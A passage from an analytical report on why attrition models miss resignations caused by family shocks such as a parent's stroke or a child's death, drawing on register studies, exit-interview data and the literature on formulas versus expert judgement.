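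More recent figures come from exit interviews conducted by Work Institute, an American consultancy. Its *Why Employees Are Leaving and How They Rate Their Experience* (2026) attributes 13.0% of separations in the first quarter of 2026 to health and family reasons, based on 2,888 interviews. Its *Quarterly Workforce Trends Report Q1 2026* (2026) puts the share for caring for a child or an elderly relative at 4.9%. The next quarter's figures were 11.5% and 4.2%, according to its *Quarterly Workforce Trends Report Q2 2026* (2026). Excluding retirements would raise the first-quarter share for health and family to about 15%. The interviews presumably cover the consultancy's clients rather than a random sample of employers. Still, caring duties seem to be the stated main reason for roughly one departure in 20, well below 19%.

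These percentages describe only leavers, so they don't show how likely a person is to leave after a personal shock. Holtom and Inderrieden had no data on shocks among the people who stayed. If 19 of the 100 leavers in the invented workforce of 1,000 had a personal shock, the likelihood of leaving after one depends on how many of the 900 stayers had one too. If 150 did, then 19 of the 169 people with a shock left, or 11%, barely above the base rate of 10%. If only 30 did, then 19 of 49 left, or 39%. An employer would have good reason to treat a personal shock as a warning in the second case but hardly any in the first.

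Morrell and colleagues mention one study that did cover both groups. It found that shocks played a part more often in decisions to leave than in decisions to stay. But it included only 84 American accountants, and just 14% of those approached replied.

### Leavers who do not fit the paths

In the first large test of the five-path model, Lee, Mitchell and three colleagues studied 229 accountants who had left their firms and could match 93% of them to one of the paths. Most later tests by other researchers have been less successful.

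Morrell and colleagues surveyed nurses who had left eight NHS trusts and received 352 usable replies. They applied a theory of quitting that takes account of life outside work, but could not classify 81 of the nurses, or 23%. Classification failed more often for nurses with dependants and for those who thought the trust could have done nothing to keep them. These were probably the nurses whose lives outside work mattered most in their decision to leave.

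The questionnaire was part of the trouble, because it measured image violation by asking about "personal goals", which many nurses seem to have taken to mean personal goals at work. One nurse had thoroughly enjoyed the job and left because "I missed the sea", yet strongly agreed that staying would have allowed them to achieve most of their personal goals. The researchers found signs of image violation in the written answers of 41 of 60 leavers whose scores showed none. Better questions could have made up to 37 of the 81 failures fit, raising the share that fitted from 77% to about 88%.

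Better questions would still have left some nurses unclassified, because the paths do not cover every way of leaving. Of the unclassified nurses, 27 were not dissatisfied with their jobs, and all 27 had another offer. In the model, a satisfied person who leaves after a shock always does so without looking for work first. If the office manager had spent two months finding a post near her father's home before resigning, she would have had a shock, a job she liked, a search and an offer, and no path combines these. Yet finding a new job first is a sensible way to deal with a family crisis, especially for a nurse, who can find work in most towns. Only three of the 352 nurses fitted any of the paths that end without an offer.

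Osiwalska (2026), in *From Reactive to Calculated Quits*, found an even poorer fit in Poland. She interviewed 160 call-centre employees at a bank about the last job they had left, and the original model fitted only 18.1% of them. All had searched for or considered alternatives and had an offer before they resigned. On average, 7.2 months passed between their first thought of leaving and their last day, including 5.3 months before they decided. She concludes that quitting has become more calculated and less of a reaction to events.

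Her sample can't settle this because everyone in it worked at the bank, which excluded anyone who had given up work to look after a parent and was still doing so. People who quit without an offer and found work later could have taken part, so the absence of any in the sample is informative. The result is good evidence about people who change employers, but not about how often people leave work altogether.

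The Polish findings mostly contradict the original model's rule that a person with a script leaves without searching. Of the call-centre staff, 77% had a script, and everyone with a script also considered alternatives. The findings don't count against shocks as such, since 43% of Osiwalska's leavers reported one. The share among Morrell's nurses works out at 44%, including the unclassified. Both shares are lower than the 58% Holtom and Inderrieden found, but their judges counted job offers and new businesses as shocks, whereas Morrell and colleagues left out questions about unsolicited offers.

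Osiwalska added three paths that combine a script with a search and an offer, and the fit rose to 87.5%. Adding paths nearly always raises the fit. Six yes-or-no ingredients can combine in 64 ways, and a model with a path for each would fit everyone without explaining anything. The same additions also raised the fit from 19% to 77% in an earlier study of construction professionals, which is better evidence for them. But the model only sorts people who have already left, so even a perfect fit would not identify who is going to leave.

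Exit interviews show a messier process than the questionnaires do. In *Shocks and final straws*, Kulik, Treuren and Bordia (2012) used these interviews to match leavers to the model's paths and found general support for the model. They also found that some people left only after a combination of shocks, such as a push from the current job and a pull from another. Others were already dissatisfied and thinking of leaving when a "final straw" confirmed the decision. A mother's fall might be a shock to one employee and a final straw to a colleague who has hated the shift pattern for a year. Both might give "family reasons" for leaving, although a change of shifts could have kept the colleague.

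Caring duties may also make an ordinary job harder to bear. Kefis and Eldridge, in *NHS leavers 'care too much not too little'*, report that 44% of 4,735 NHS leavers left because they were dissatisfied with their job, their organisation or both, and that dissatisfaction was highest among several groups, including staff with caring responsibilities. Both work for companies that sell retention services to the NHS, and they don't give the figure for carers. If the pattern is right, some departures that employers attribute to dissatisfaction began with caring duties at home.

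### Leaving an employer, leaving work and working less

Leavers' own accounts can't show what would have happened without the event. Researchers need a comparison group for that, and most have used national registers of earnings and employment. These registers cover whole populations, but the question researchers can answer with them differs slightly from the employer's question of who will quit. An office manager whose father has a stroke, for example, could change her working life in at least three ways.

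| What she does | Does her employer lose her? | What a national register shows |
|---|---|---|
| Takes a job near her father | Yes | She is still employed |
| Stops working | Yes | She is no longer employed |
| Stays but works fewer hours | No | She is employed and earns less |

A register study can therefore find no effect on employment even when many people have changed employers. It can also overstate departures, because someone on long sick leave may have almost no earnings but still have a job to go back to.

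### What the death of a child does to employment

The most detailed evidence on bereavement concerns the death of a child. In *The economics of grief*, van den Berg, Lundborg and Vikström (2012) used Swedish registers to follow 1,811 mothers and 1,560 fathers who had lost a child aged 1 to 24 in an accident, and matched each parent with ten similar parents who had not lost a child. They chose accidents because families can't see them coming. When a child died of cancer, the parents' earnings had begun to fall several years before the death, so comparing earnings before and after the death would have missed part of the effect.

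Their method is a version of difference-in-differences:

effect = (bereaved parents after − bereaved parents before) − (other parents after − other parents before)

The first bracket measures how the bereaved parents' employment changed. The second removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by a recession or approaching retirement. "Before" is the average of the four years before the death. The table gives the estimated effect on the share of parents in work, in percentage points. About 70% of them were in work the year before the death.

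| | Mothers | Fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the death | −2.1 | −2.0 |
| One year later | −5.8 | −4.3 |
| Two years later | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| Four years later | −3.3 | −2.8 |
| Six years later | −2.1 | −2.1 |

Two years after the death, about six fewer mothers in every 100 were employed than would have been otherwise. Not all of them had resigned. The study counts people as employed only if they earned more than a low annual threshold, so a mother on sick leave for most of the year could be counted as not employed. In the year after the death, mothers' average earnings fell by about 19,700 kronor and their sickness benefits rose by about 15,800, which suggests that sick leave accounts for much of the early drop. Parental leave probably explains some of the second-year drop, because bereaved mothers were more likely than others to have another baby.

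The lasting effect is smaller. The published version, *The Economics of Grief* (2017), reports that the loss of a child caused 4% of previously employed parents to be out of work five years later, mostly because they had left the labour force. There was no lasting rise in unemployment benefits, so most of those who stopped working do not seem to have been looking for another job. Annual income was still about 10% lower after six years. Part of that loss fell on parents who had kept working, although the registers can't show whether they worked fewer hours or earned less per hour.

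One shock can also lead to another. Six years after the death, mothers who had been married were 5.3 percentage points less likely to still be married, and some people leave a job or a town because of a separation.

These are large effects for a statistical study of employment, but most bereaved parents went on working, so an employer that assumed a grieving parent was about to resign would usually be wrong. The death of a child is also very rare. About one Swedish child in 4,000 died in a given year, and accidents caused less than a third of those deaths. The death of a partner is far more common, but van den Berg and colleagues found that earlier research on people who had lost a spouse, parent, sibling or twin dealt only with their health.

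### What happens when a parent needs care

Many more employees will at some point have a parent who suddenly needs help. *Effects of Health Shocks on Adult Children's Labor Market Outcomes and Well-Being* (Ramirez Lizardi, Fevang and colleagues, 2024) studied Norwegians aged 35 to 65 whose widowed, divorced or otherwise single parent had a first stroke or hip fracture. It compared 75,841 of them with 66,184 people whose parent had one three years later. This is a good comparison because the two groups come from similar families and differ mainly in when the stroke or fracture happened.

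The most visible response was sick leave. In the quarter of a parent's stroke or fracture, the chance of a short sick leave rose by 1.7 percentage points from about 9%, with increases of 2.1 points for daughters and 1.2 for sons. Norwegian sick pay is meant only for the employee's own illness, but employees have a financial reason to use it for caregiving because it normally replaces full earnings, while leave to care for a relative is often unpaid. However, diagnoses of stress, anxiety and similar conditions also increased, so many of these employees may have been ill themselves. Employment and earnings fell only slightly over the next two years, and the researchers could barely distinguish the drop from chance.

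The effects varied sharply with how long the parent survived. When the parent died within three months, short sick leave rose by 5.7 points and long sick leave by 2.5. When the parent lived for between three and 12 months, employment and earnings also fell slightly. Little changed for the three-quarters whose parent survived for more than a year. A stroke also doesn't always create a need for care, since 57% of Norwegian patients manage everyday life without help three months later.

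Results from other countries vary. Rellstab, Bakx and colleagues (2018) found that a parent's unexpected hospitalisation had no effect on employment or earnings in the Netherlands. In *Health of Parents, Their Children's Labor Supply*, Frimmel, Halla and colleagues (2025) found that children in Austria did less paid work after a health shock abruptly made a parent dependent on care. The effect was stronger for daughters and for children who lived nearby, which fits their view that caregiving is the most likely cause. Brito and Contreras (2024) found that a parent's first hospital stay for cancer reduced employment and earnings among daughters in Chile but not among sons. Daughters' earnings fell by 11% relative to sons'.

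Public care probably explains some of this. Norwegians have a legal right to publicly funded long-term care, and adult children have no legal duty to provide it, whereas in much of the world families provide nearly all of the care. But policy alone can't explain the gap between the Netherlands and Chile, because the studies also looked at different illnesses. A daughter usually has much less to do for a parent who recovers after a hospital stay than for one with cancer.

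People may also keep their jobs but work fewer hours. In the United States, Casella and Mazzone (2023) found that young workers' hours fell by about 3% after a parent's health suddenly worsened, while their income fell by 9% and took about eight years to recover. The drop in hours explains only about a third of the lost income. Some of the rest may come from moves to lower-paid jobs that are closer to home or easier to combine with caring, and each of those moves would involve a resignation.

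A child's illness seems to affect mothers most. Breivik and Costa-Ramón (2023) used Finnish and Norwegian registers to compare families whose child fell seriously ill with families whose child fell seriously ill some years later. Mothers' earnings dropped sharply and stayed lower, while fathers' earnings did not change significantly. Norway's public services, which seem to protect most people when a parent has a stroke, did not prevent the drop in mothers' earnings.

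All these figures are averages over everyone with a sick relative, including people who do little of the caring. If one of three siblings does all of it, the effect on that person could be three times the family's average. The national figures would then greatly understate the risk for that sibling's employer and overstate it for the other siblings' employers, who face almost none.

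## What bereavement and caregiving look like in company data

An employer would benefit from knowing which employees do all the caring for a relative without help from their siblings. But employers set up personnel databases to pay people and count their days off, so the databases have few fields for recording a family crisis.

### Following a stroke through the records

Suppose an office manager's father has a stroke on Tuesday 3 March, and she resigns three weeks later. Her employer recalculates its risk scores on the first of each month. The table gives an invented but plausible version of those weeks.

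| Date | What happens | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Nothing unusual | A risk score of 6% |
| 3 March | Her father has a stroke; she phones her manager and drives to the hospital | Nothing |
| 4–6 March | She stays near the hospital | Three days of annual leave |
| 9–13 March | She works from her father's house and catches up at night | A normal working week |
| 16–20 March | She can't sleep, and her doctor signs her off work | Five days of sickness, coded as stress |
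| 24 March | She resigns | A leaving date and the reason "personal" |
| 1 April | The employer recalculates the scores | No new score, because she has resigned |

Suppose an employee's father has a stroke. He lives three hours away, and nobody else can look after him. Her manager hears about it by phone the same day, but the call doesn't create a record, so the company's data shows none of this. The employer's last estimate of her risk of leaving dates from before the stroke.

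Austin and Heyes (2020), in *Supporting working carers*, analysed a representative survey of 970 employees in England and Wales who looked after a relative or friend. Over the previous year, 46% had used annual leave to provide care, 43% had rearranged their work informally and 15% had taken sick leave. Only 13% had formally asked for flexible working. Annual leave, the most common method, is also the least informative for a model because everybody takes it.

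A bereavement is usually easier to see in the data, since people need time off for the funeral and many employers have a leave code for it. But the code may not distinguish a child's death from a grandparent's, and the leave lasts only a few days. Among the Swedish mothers who had lost a child, the drop in employment was largest two years after the death. By then, a model that uses the past 12 months of absence would no longer include the bereavement leave.

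### Four reasons the model misses her

The event may be missing from the data, as the phone call on 3 March was. A better algorithm can't fix this, because a model gives two employees with identical records the same score, whatever is happening at home.

News of a bereavement or a relative's illness may also reach the database too late. If an employee resigns three weeks after a relative's stroke, the chance that the employer updates its scores between the two events is about 70% with monthly updates and 23% with quarterly ones. Both figures assume that someone records the stroke on the day it happens. At the American contact centre, Hess used April's data to predict June's departures, so nothing that happened in May could change a score.

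Sometimes the data contain only a proxy for the event, a measurable stand-in such as sickness absence or falling output. The five days of sickness in the table are a fairly poor proxy for the stroke.

Finally, the event may be too rare for the software to estimate its effect. Suppose an employer with 1,000 staff did record parents' strokes, and that ten employees had a parent who suffered one in a given year. If two of the ten resigned that year, that is 20%, twice the base rate, but with only ten people the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) deleted very rare characteristics from their data on American families because these tended to produce spurious correlations and make the predictions worse. The death of a child is rarer still. At the Swedish rate of about one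 in 4,000 a year, an employer with 20,000 staff who had one child each would see about five such deaths annually. Employers could pool their records to get larger numbers, but only if they had recorded the deaths.

### How grief comes to look like disengagement

Over the same three months, two colleagues might each take six days off sick, miss two deadlines, skip the staff survey and not apply for a promotion. One is bored and has interviews elsewhere, while the other is grieving for a mother who died in January. Their rows in the database would be the same, so the model would give them the same score and their manager the same explanation: more absence, lower output and no recent promotion.

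A manager could easily read that list as a sign of lost interest in the job. More demanding assignments helped keep the IBM engineer, but they could make things worse for a grieving employee, and a warning about performance almost certainly would.

Caring duties affect several of the inputs that SHRM says these models usually use. Most of the carers in Austin and Heyes's survey had found it hard to concentrate at work at some point in the year, and 36% had turned down a job or promotion, or decided not to apply for one, because of their caring role. In a personnel record, that looks like a stalled career. Yet many carers are strongly attached to their jobs. In Carers UK's *Work offers a lifeline to unpaid carers*, 74% of employed carers said that work was good for their health and wellbeing, and some described it as respite.

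Another problem with performance ratings is that they depend on the manager's opinion. *Supporting potential carers to make informed decisions about work and care*, a British government publication, describes how employers try to help but can, over time, lose patience and begin to doubt a carer's reliability. A carer's falling rating may therefore partly reflect the manager's doubts.

Other carers hide the strain. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed had worked evenings to make up for time spent caring, and almost as many had worked weekends. Someone who answers emails at 11 p.m. after a day at the hospital may look unusually committed in activity data.

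Sickness absence is a weak proxy, judging by the Norwegian study of parents' strokes and hip fractures. In the quarter of the stroke or fracture, the chance of a short sick leave rose from about 9% to 10.7%. Suppose that 100 of an employer's 10,000 staff have a parent who suffers one this quarter. About 11 of them will take a short sick leave, and so will about 890 of the other 9,900. A parent's stroke or fracture would therefore explain at most about one in 80 of the short sick leaves.

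### What the overall figures can hide

These gaps could matter a good deal in the invented workforce of 1,000, where the model flags 60 of the 100 leavers and 180 of the 900 stayers. Suppose 19 of the leavers go for personal reasons, the share Holtom and Inderrieden found, and nothing in the data reflects those reasons. The model will then flag only about 20% of these 19 people, the same rate at which it wrongly flags stayers.

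| Reason for leaving | Leavers | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 19 | About 4 | 20% |
| Other | 81 | About 56 | 69% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

This is only an illustration. The 19% may not hold for other workforces, and some departures for personal reasons show up in company data. If sickness absence and other proxies doubled the share of these leavers that the model flagged, it would identify about eight of the 19.

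The employer might never notice the difference between the groups, because recall is still 60% overall and precision is still 25%. It could check by grouping past leavers by the reason they gave and calculating recall for each group. The results would depend on how well those reasons were recorded, and "personal" can cover many different reasons.

Departures that leave no trace in company data also limit how accurate any model can be. In this example, a model that made no mistakes about anyone else would still flag only 81 of the 100 leavers. Its AUC would be about 0.905, because it would do no better than chance on the 19% of leaver–stayer pairs that include one of the other 19 leavers. The Italian company's model had an AUC of 0.999. If personal departures were similarly common there, nearly all of them must have left some trace in the records. That is hard to believe, and it is one more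 reason to suspect a leak in the data.

### Who tells the employer, and who doesn't

Many staff tell their employer about these events, but seldom in a way that creates a record. Of the carers in Austin and Heyes's survey, 62% said their employer knew about their caring role unofficially, 19% said it knew officially, and 18% said it didn't know. About half had talked to their line manager and 13% to someone in HR, while 28% had told nobody at work. A model that used every official record of caring would still miss about four carers in five.

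Of those who had kept quiet, 39% said they didn't believe telling anyone would change anything, and 22% said people didn't talk about such things where they worked. Austin and Heyes also list fear of damage to one's job or career as a barrier. The doubts about whether telling anyone would help have some basis. *Over half of employers are 'failing to inform cancer carers'*, in HRreview, reports a survey of people caring for someone with cancer in which 52% said their employer had made no reasonable adjustments after they disclosed their caring role.

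Even if an employer knew which employees were carers, it would still not know who was about to resign, because many carers who consider leaving will stay. In Austin and Heyes's sample, 24% were considering giving up their job because of caring. Carers UK's *The 'tipping point'* reports that 47% were considering either shorter hours or leaving, based on a survey of more than 10,500 carers, although those under the most strain may have been the most likely to respond.

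Bereaved employees probably tell their employer about the death more often than carers mention their caring, if only to get time off. They may find it much harder to admit six months later that they still can't concentrate.

Staff surveys and exit interviews could fill some of the gaps if people answered candidly. *Worker Mistrust Leads to Flawed Data in Engagement Surveys* (Zielinski, 2022) reports experts' concern that growing mistrust, including fear of consequences, makes answers less honest. Some employers now use AI interviewers instead. In December 2026 TechRadar covered a report claiming that workers would be more honest with an AI than with a human in an exit interview (Cawley, *'An exit interview is an expensive time to discover a management problem'*, 2026). People's predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence of how they will act. Such a claim is also worth little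 without the sample size, the question wording and who paid for the research, since companies that sell AI interviewers would gain from the result.

*Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (2026) reports on real interviews at a consulting firm, where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a good rating, the employee gave a favourable rating but later voiced a substantial concern. Employees also softened their concerns and limited how much they disclosed. The study compared the AI interview only with a survey, so a human interviewer who asked follow-up questions might have done just as well.

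People may answer differently when a chatbot asks the questions, according to The Irish Times' *Would you tell an AI interviewer what you really think?* (2026), and a headline in the International Business Times UK quotes workers who call AI exit interviews "gross" and "disrespectful". Even a candid exit interview comes too late to help the person leaving, though it could give the employer a more accurate record of why people go.

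### Would more data solve the problem?

One response would be for employers to collect more data. They already have the technology to analyse messages, issue wearable devices and run language models on anything staff write, though the law in many places restricts the use of health and family information.

Green (2026), in *Employee listening*, reports that software that rates the tone of workplace messages can detect a team's falling mood but not the cause. One grieving person may hardly change the team's average, and software that scored her messages individually would still be measuring only a proxy for how she felt. Similarly, a wristband might detect that the office manager is sleeping four hours a night, but grief and a new baby could produce the same readings.

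Language models that read free text are more promising because they could identify the cause itself. If the office manager had typed "Dad's had a stroke, I'm driving up now" instead of phoning, a current model would recognise the emergency. But it would need access to the message, and employees who knew that software was reading their messages might phone instead, so the employer would miss the events it was looking for.

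A Dutch contest suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some trained models on government registers with records of about four million people. Others used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for only 987 people in the training data. The contest scored predictions by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raised its score. Adjusted for this, the survey model scored 0.63, so the far larger registers still gave no advantage.

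The survey asked people whether they intended to have a child. A simple model based on that answer alone scored 0.64, and two leading models did much worse when the researchers removed that answer. The register model improved little with more than about 100,000 training records. A language model trained on people's records, rewritten as text, was more advanced than ordinary decision trees but scored slightly lower, at 0.57.

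For an employer, the equivalent would be to ask staff whether they plan to leave. But staff have far more reason to mislead their employer about wanting to quit than people have to mislead researchers about wanting a child. An employer could therefore buy extensive monitoring and still not know whether staff plan to leave, which is the information that would help most.

### Missing data and events nobody could foresee

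Some of the difficulty would remain even if everyone were candid. The best-known evidence comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest based on a long-running study of American children born around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had faced hardship, from thousands of facts about each family collected between the child's birth and age nine. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the study covered more than 4,200 families, and all 160 models entered in the contest performed poorly.

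This research usually measures accuracy with R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect prediction. The best R² for school grades was 0.19. Cantrell and colleagues later extended the test to 484 outcomes in the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the models typically improved on a single-input model by only about 0.01. Some stable facts were far more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and household income (0.53).

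Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of these families to find out why the predictions failed. They divide a model's average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose records are identical. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction for those people and their true average. Suppose 100 employees have identical records and ten of them leave. If the model gives each a 10% chance of leaving, it has no learning error, but its average squared error is still (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100, or 0.09.

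"Irreducible" error is error that can't be reduced with the data at hand. Suppose the employer learns that five of the 100 have a parent who has just had a stroke, and that three of those five are among the ten leavers. If it gives each of the five a 60% chance of leaving and each of the other 95 a 7.4% chance, the error falls to about 0.077. Most of the error remains because the employer still can't distinguish the seven leavers among those 95 from the 88 who stayed.

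The interviews revealed several sources of error that employers face too. Bella, whose parents had steady jobs, was a happy child until her father died. His death came after the last survey the models could use, and she later dropped out of school. Lola did better than predicted, with help from her grandparents and an elderly neighbour that the survey had not measured. Hennessey said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but the two fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Company data can have similar gaps, such as a stroke that happens after the last update, a caring duty that nobody recorded or a crisis that appears only as "stress".

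Rare events add to learning error because the software has too few cases to estimate their effect. Lundberg and colleagues explain why more data is only a partial solution. Data on more people reduces learning error but not irreducible error. More facts about each person can reduce irreducible error but may increase learning error, because the model has more combinations of facts to estimate from the same number of people.

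Employers have a big advantage over these researchers because they usually predict months ahead, not six years. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) notes of the same contest that a long gap leaves many shocks unobserved and lowers the maximum possible accuracy. The poor results for teenagers therefore don't show that resignations are equally hard to predict, and the German agency's model did far better than chance.

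Even six months is long compared with how quickly a family event can lead to a resignation. Suppose an employer calculates scores on 1 January for the period to the end of June, and that people who leave because of a parent's stroke always resign three weeks after it. If these resignations are spread evenly over the six months, only about 12% of them would follow strokes that had already happened by 1 January. An employer that knew everything about its employees' lives on that date would still not know who the other 88% would be. When employees decide more slowly, as Osiwalska's call-centre staff did, an employer has much longer to find out about the event.

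To estimate the role of chance, the Dutch researchers simulated births in a population where the model had every relevant fact about people's plans and only conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were random. The best possible F1 for the survey data was between 0.86 and 0.94, while the best anyone achieved was 0.76. Chance in reproduction therefore explained only part of the shortfall, and better data might close some of the rest. Nobody has a comparable simulation for strokes and resignations, where the chance events are more varied.

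Nobody could have known on 1 March that the office manager's father would have a stroke two days later. Her manager knew about it by the evening of 3 March, and the employer could have acted on that knowledge for the next three weeks, even though the database had no record of it.

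## What managers know and how well they predict departures

On the evening of 3 March, the evidence about whether the office manager would leave consisted of a risk score of 6% and what she had told her manager on the phone. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what to do when a formula and a well-informed person disagree. Paul Meehl, the American psychologist who did most to start the argument, thought formulas usually predicted behaviour at least as well as experts. But he also described a kind of case in which any sensible person would ignore the formula.

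### The broken leg

Suppose a formula that uses a professor's age, subject and personality gives a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he broke his leg this morning. Anyone who heard this would lower the estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that nobody in the past records had one, but the doctor doesn't need those records to know that a broken leg makes it hard to go out.

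This reasoning needs a fact that is certain and nearly decisive, and most facts about employees are neither. How far a new fact should move a risk score depends on how much more common it is among people who are about to leave:

new odds = old odds × (share of leavers with the fact / share of stayers with the fact)

A score of 6% means odds of about 0.064. A fact that is ten times more common among leavers than among stayers raises the odds to 0.64, which is a chance of 39%. To reach 95%, the fact would have to be about 300 times more common. It might be strong enough evidence that an employee's husband has signed a contract for a job in Canada and the family has already sold their house.

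A parent's stroke is not usually a broken-leg case, as the Norwegian study showed. But the office manager's boss also knows that her father can't live alone any more and that nobody else can look after him. Together these facts come much closer to one, although nobody has data on how often people in exactly that position resign.

Managers can also know why someone will stay. A model might flag a nurse as likely to leave because she has a long commute and has spent four years in the same role, while her ward manager knows that she turned down a job at a nearer hospital last week. MHR, which sells HR software, admits that HR systems hold no information about an employee's daily dealings with colleagues and managers, or about "external personal factors". The admission is more believable because MHR has a commercial reason to claim the opposite.

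### Why formulas usually beat experts

The general evidence on expert judgement is against giving managers the last word. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) examined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. It compared clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts mentally, with mechanical prediction, in which a formula combines them the same way every time.

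The formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience didn't remove the experts' disadvantage. They did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which is a concern for managers because they get much of their extra knowledge by talking to people.

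*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) addresses the same question for choosing staff and students. It combines 25 samples from 17 studies. With one partial exception, the experts in every comparison had all the information that went into the formula. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and what happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

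| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the formula's correlation of 0.44 means that the higher-scoring of two applicants turns out to be the better worker about 65% of the time. For judgement, with a correlation of 0.28, it is about 59%. Neither is impressive, but judgement came out ahead in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 students. A stricter correction for chance removed the formula's advantage on two of the five outcomes but didn't reverse it. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) also conclude that formulas match or outperform judgement in selecting staff and students, and add that practitioners seldom use them.

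Experts seem to lose accuracy mainly because they are inconsistent. A manager might treat a missed promotion as decisive for one employee and hardly consider it for the next. When researchers fit a formula to an expert's own past judgements, the formula predicts better than the expert because it applies the expert's usual weights every time. The inconsistency seldom seems to reflect real insight into particular people. According to Kuncel and colleagues, studies that measure how much experts add beyond a formula typically find little or nothing.

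A formula can still predict poorly. In *Scoring the Biographical Information Blank*, Telonson, Alexander and Barrett tried three ways of scoring application forms to predict how well sales staff would perform. Two did no better than chance, probably because the researchers worked out the weights from only 38 people. They also cite a 1960 study of turnover among female office employees in which the predictions became less accurate over time.

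The closest outcome to resignation that Kuncel and colleagues studied was whether students stayed at college. A formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with that outcome, and academic staff's predictions had a correlation of 0.42. In hiring, Government Executive's *Algorithms Make Better Hiring Decisions Than Humans* (2015) reports that low-skill service workers stayed 15% longer when employers used an algorithm to assess them. But a recruiter choosing between strangers is in a different position from a manager who has worked with someone for years.

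### How both can be true

Managers rarely know a decisive fact about an employee's life that a model lacks, so such facts hardly affect average accuracy. Suppose a manager and a model each make predictions about 1,000 employees, and only the manager knows such a fact about ten of them. The manager is right about all ten and the model is wrong about all ten. Among the other 990, the model is right 78% of the time and the manager 75%. Across all 1,000, the model is still right more often, at about 77% compared with 75% for the manager.

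The model makes about 772 correct predictions and the manager about 752. A study would correctly find the model more accurate, even though the manager was right in every case where special knowledge mattered. Using the model for the 990 and the manager for the ten would give about 782 correct predictions. It is hard to get managers to step in only for those ten. Experiments on overriding algorithms, discussed later, test whether people can do this.

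The studies also gave experts little opportunity to learn of a broken leg, meaning a rare fact that should overturn a prediction. In many of them, the extra information experts had was ordinary. Counsellors who predicted students' grades in one sample knew each student's age, high school and intended subject, which the formula left out, yet they still predicted less accurately than the formula (0.54 against 0.61). An assessor who sees an applicant for a day is unlikely to hear that her father had a stroke, but a manager may hear such news about an employee within hours.

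Kuncel and colleagues observe that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it. One solution is to have managers report what they know and use a formula to combine it. This works for facts common enough to have a known weight, such as whether someone has asked for different shifts. It doesn't work for a true broken leg, because there are too few past cases to estimate its weight.

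### Thirteen signs that someone may quit

Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom (2016), in *If You've Got Leavin' on Your Mind*, asked 92 managers and 105 students who had once quit a job how people behave before they resign. They sorted the 931 answers into 116 behaviours and dropped half of these, including leaving a CV on the printer, as too rare to be useful. They then used statistical tests to reduce the other 58 to 13.

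The 13 "pre-quitting behaviours" are mostly signs that an employee is losing interest. The employee gets less done, makes less effort, does the minimum more often and loses focus. They act less like a team player, leave early more often, and care less about customers, pleasing the manager and the organisation's mission. Their attitude gets worse, they complain more about the job and the supervisor, and they are reluctant to commit to long-term timelines.

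To test the list, the researchers surveyed managers of American funeral homes. Each manager named up to three employees, and the survey software picked one at random, which made it harder to choose an obvious case. The manager rated from 1 to 5 how much that person had shown each behaviour in the past two or three months, and estimated how likely the person was to look for another job or leave within a year. Thirteen months later, 17 of the 193 employees in the final analysis had quit.

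The behaviour ratings correlated with quitting at 0.31 and the managers' own expectations at 0.26, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample this small. When both were included in an analysis with age, sex, education, marital status, length of service and job performance, the behaviour ratings still helped to predict who quit, but the expectations added nothing significant. The managers' observations seem to have been more useful than the conclusions they drew from them, as the research on selection would suggest.

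With 17 leavers, the study is too small to establish whether managers' expectations help predict departures once behaviours are taken into account. Expectations and behaviours overlapped a good deal, so the analysis may have missed some separate value in the expectations. Managers may also have persuaded some of the people they expected to lose to stay, which would make their forecasts look less accurate.

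The size of the effect is just as uncertain. Each extra point on the behaviour scale multiplied the odds of quitting by about 6.5, which would raise a 5% chance to about 25%. But the margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 22, and an analysis with eight predictors and only 17 leavers tends to overestimate effects. The 6.5 estimate is too uncertain to use for scoring employees until someone has repeated the test in other workplaces.

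### The claim of 80% accuracy

In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Subtle’ behavioural cues predict turnover*, Gardner says the researchers' formula can predict with 80% accuracy that a worker is about to leave if he or she shows at least six of 18 behaviours. The published results give correlations and odds instead of an accuracy figure, and the final list has 13 behaviours, so it isn't clear what the 80% measures.

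If the 80% is the share of all predictions that were right, it is a poor result for a workforce like that of the funeral homes, where 176 of the 193 employees stayed and predicting that nobody would quit would have been right 91% of the time. If it means that 80% of the people with six or more signs left, the result would be far better than that of any whole-workforce model described earlier, and the claim would need much stronger evidence.

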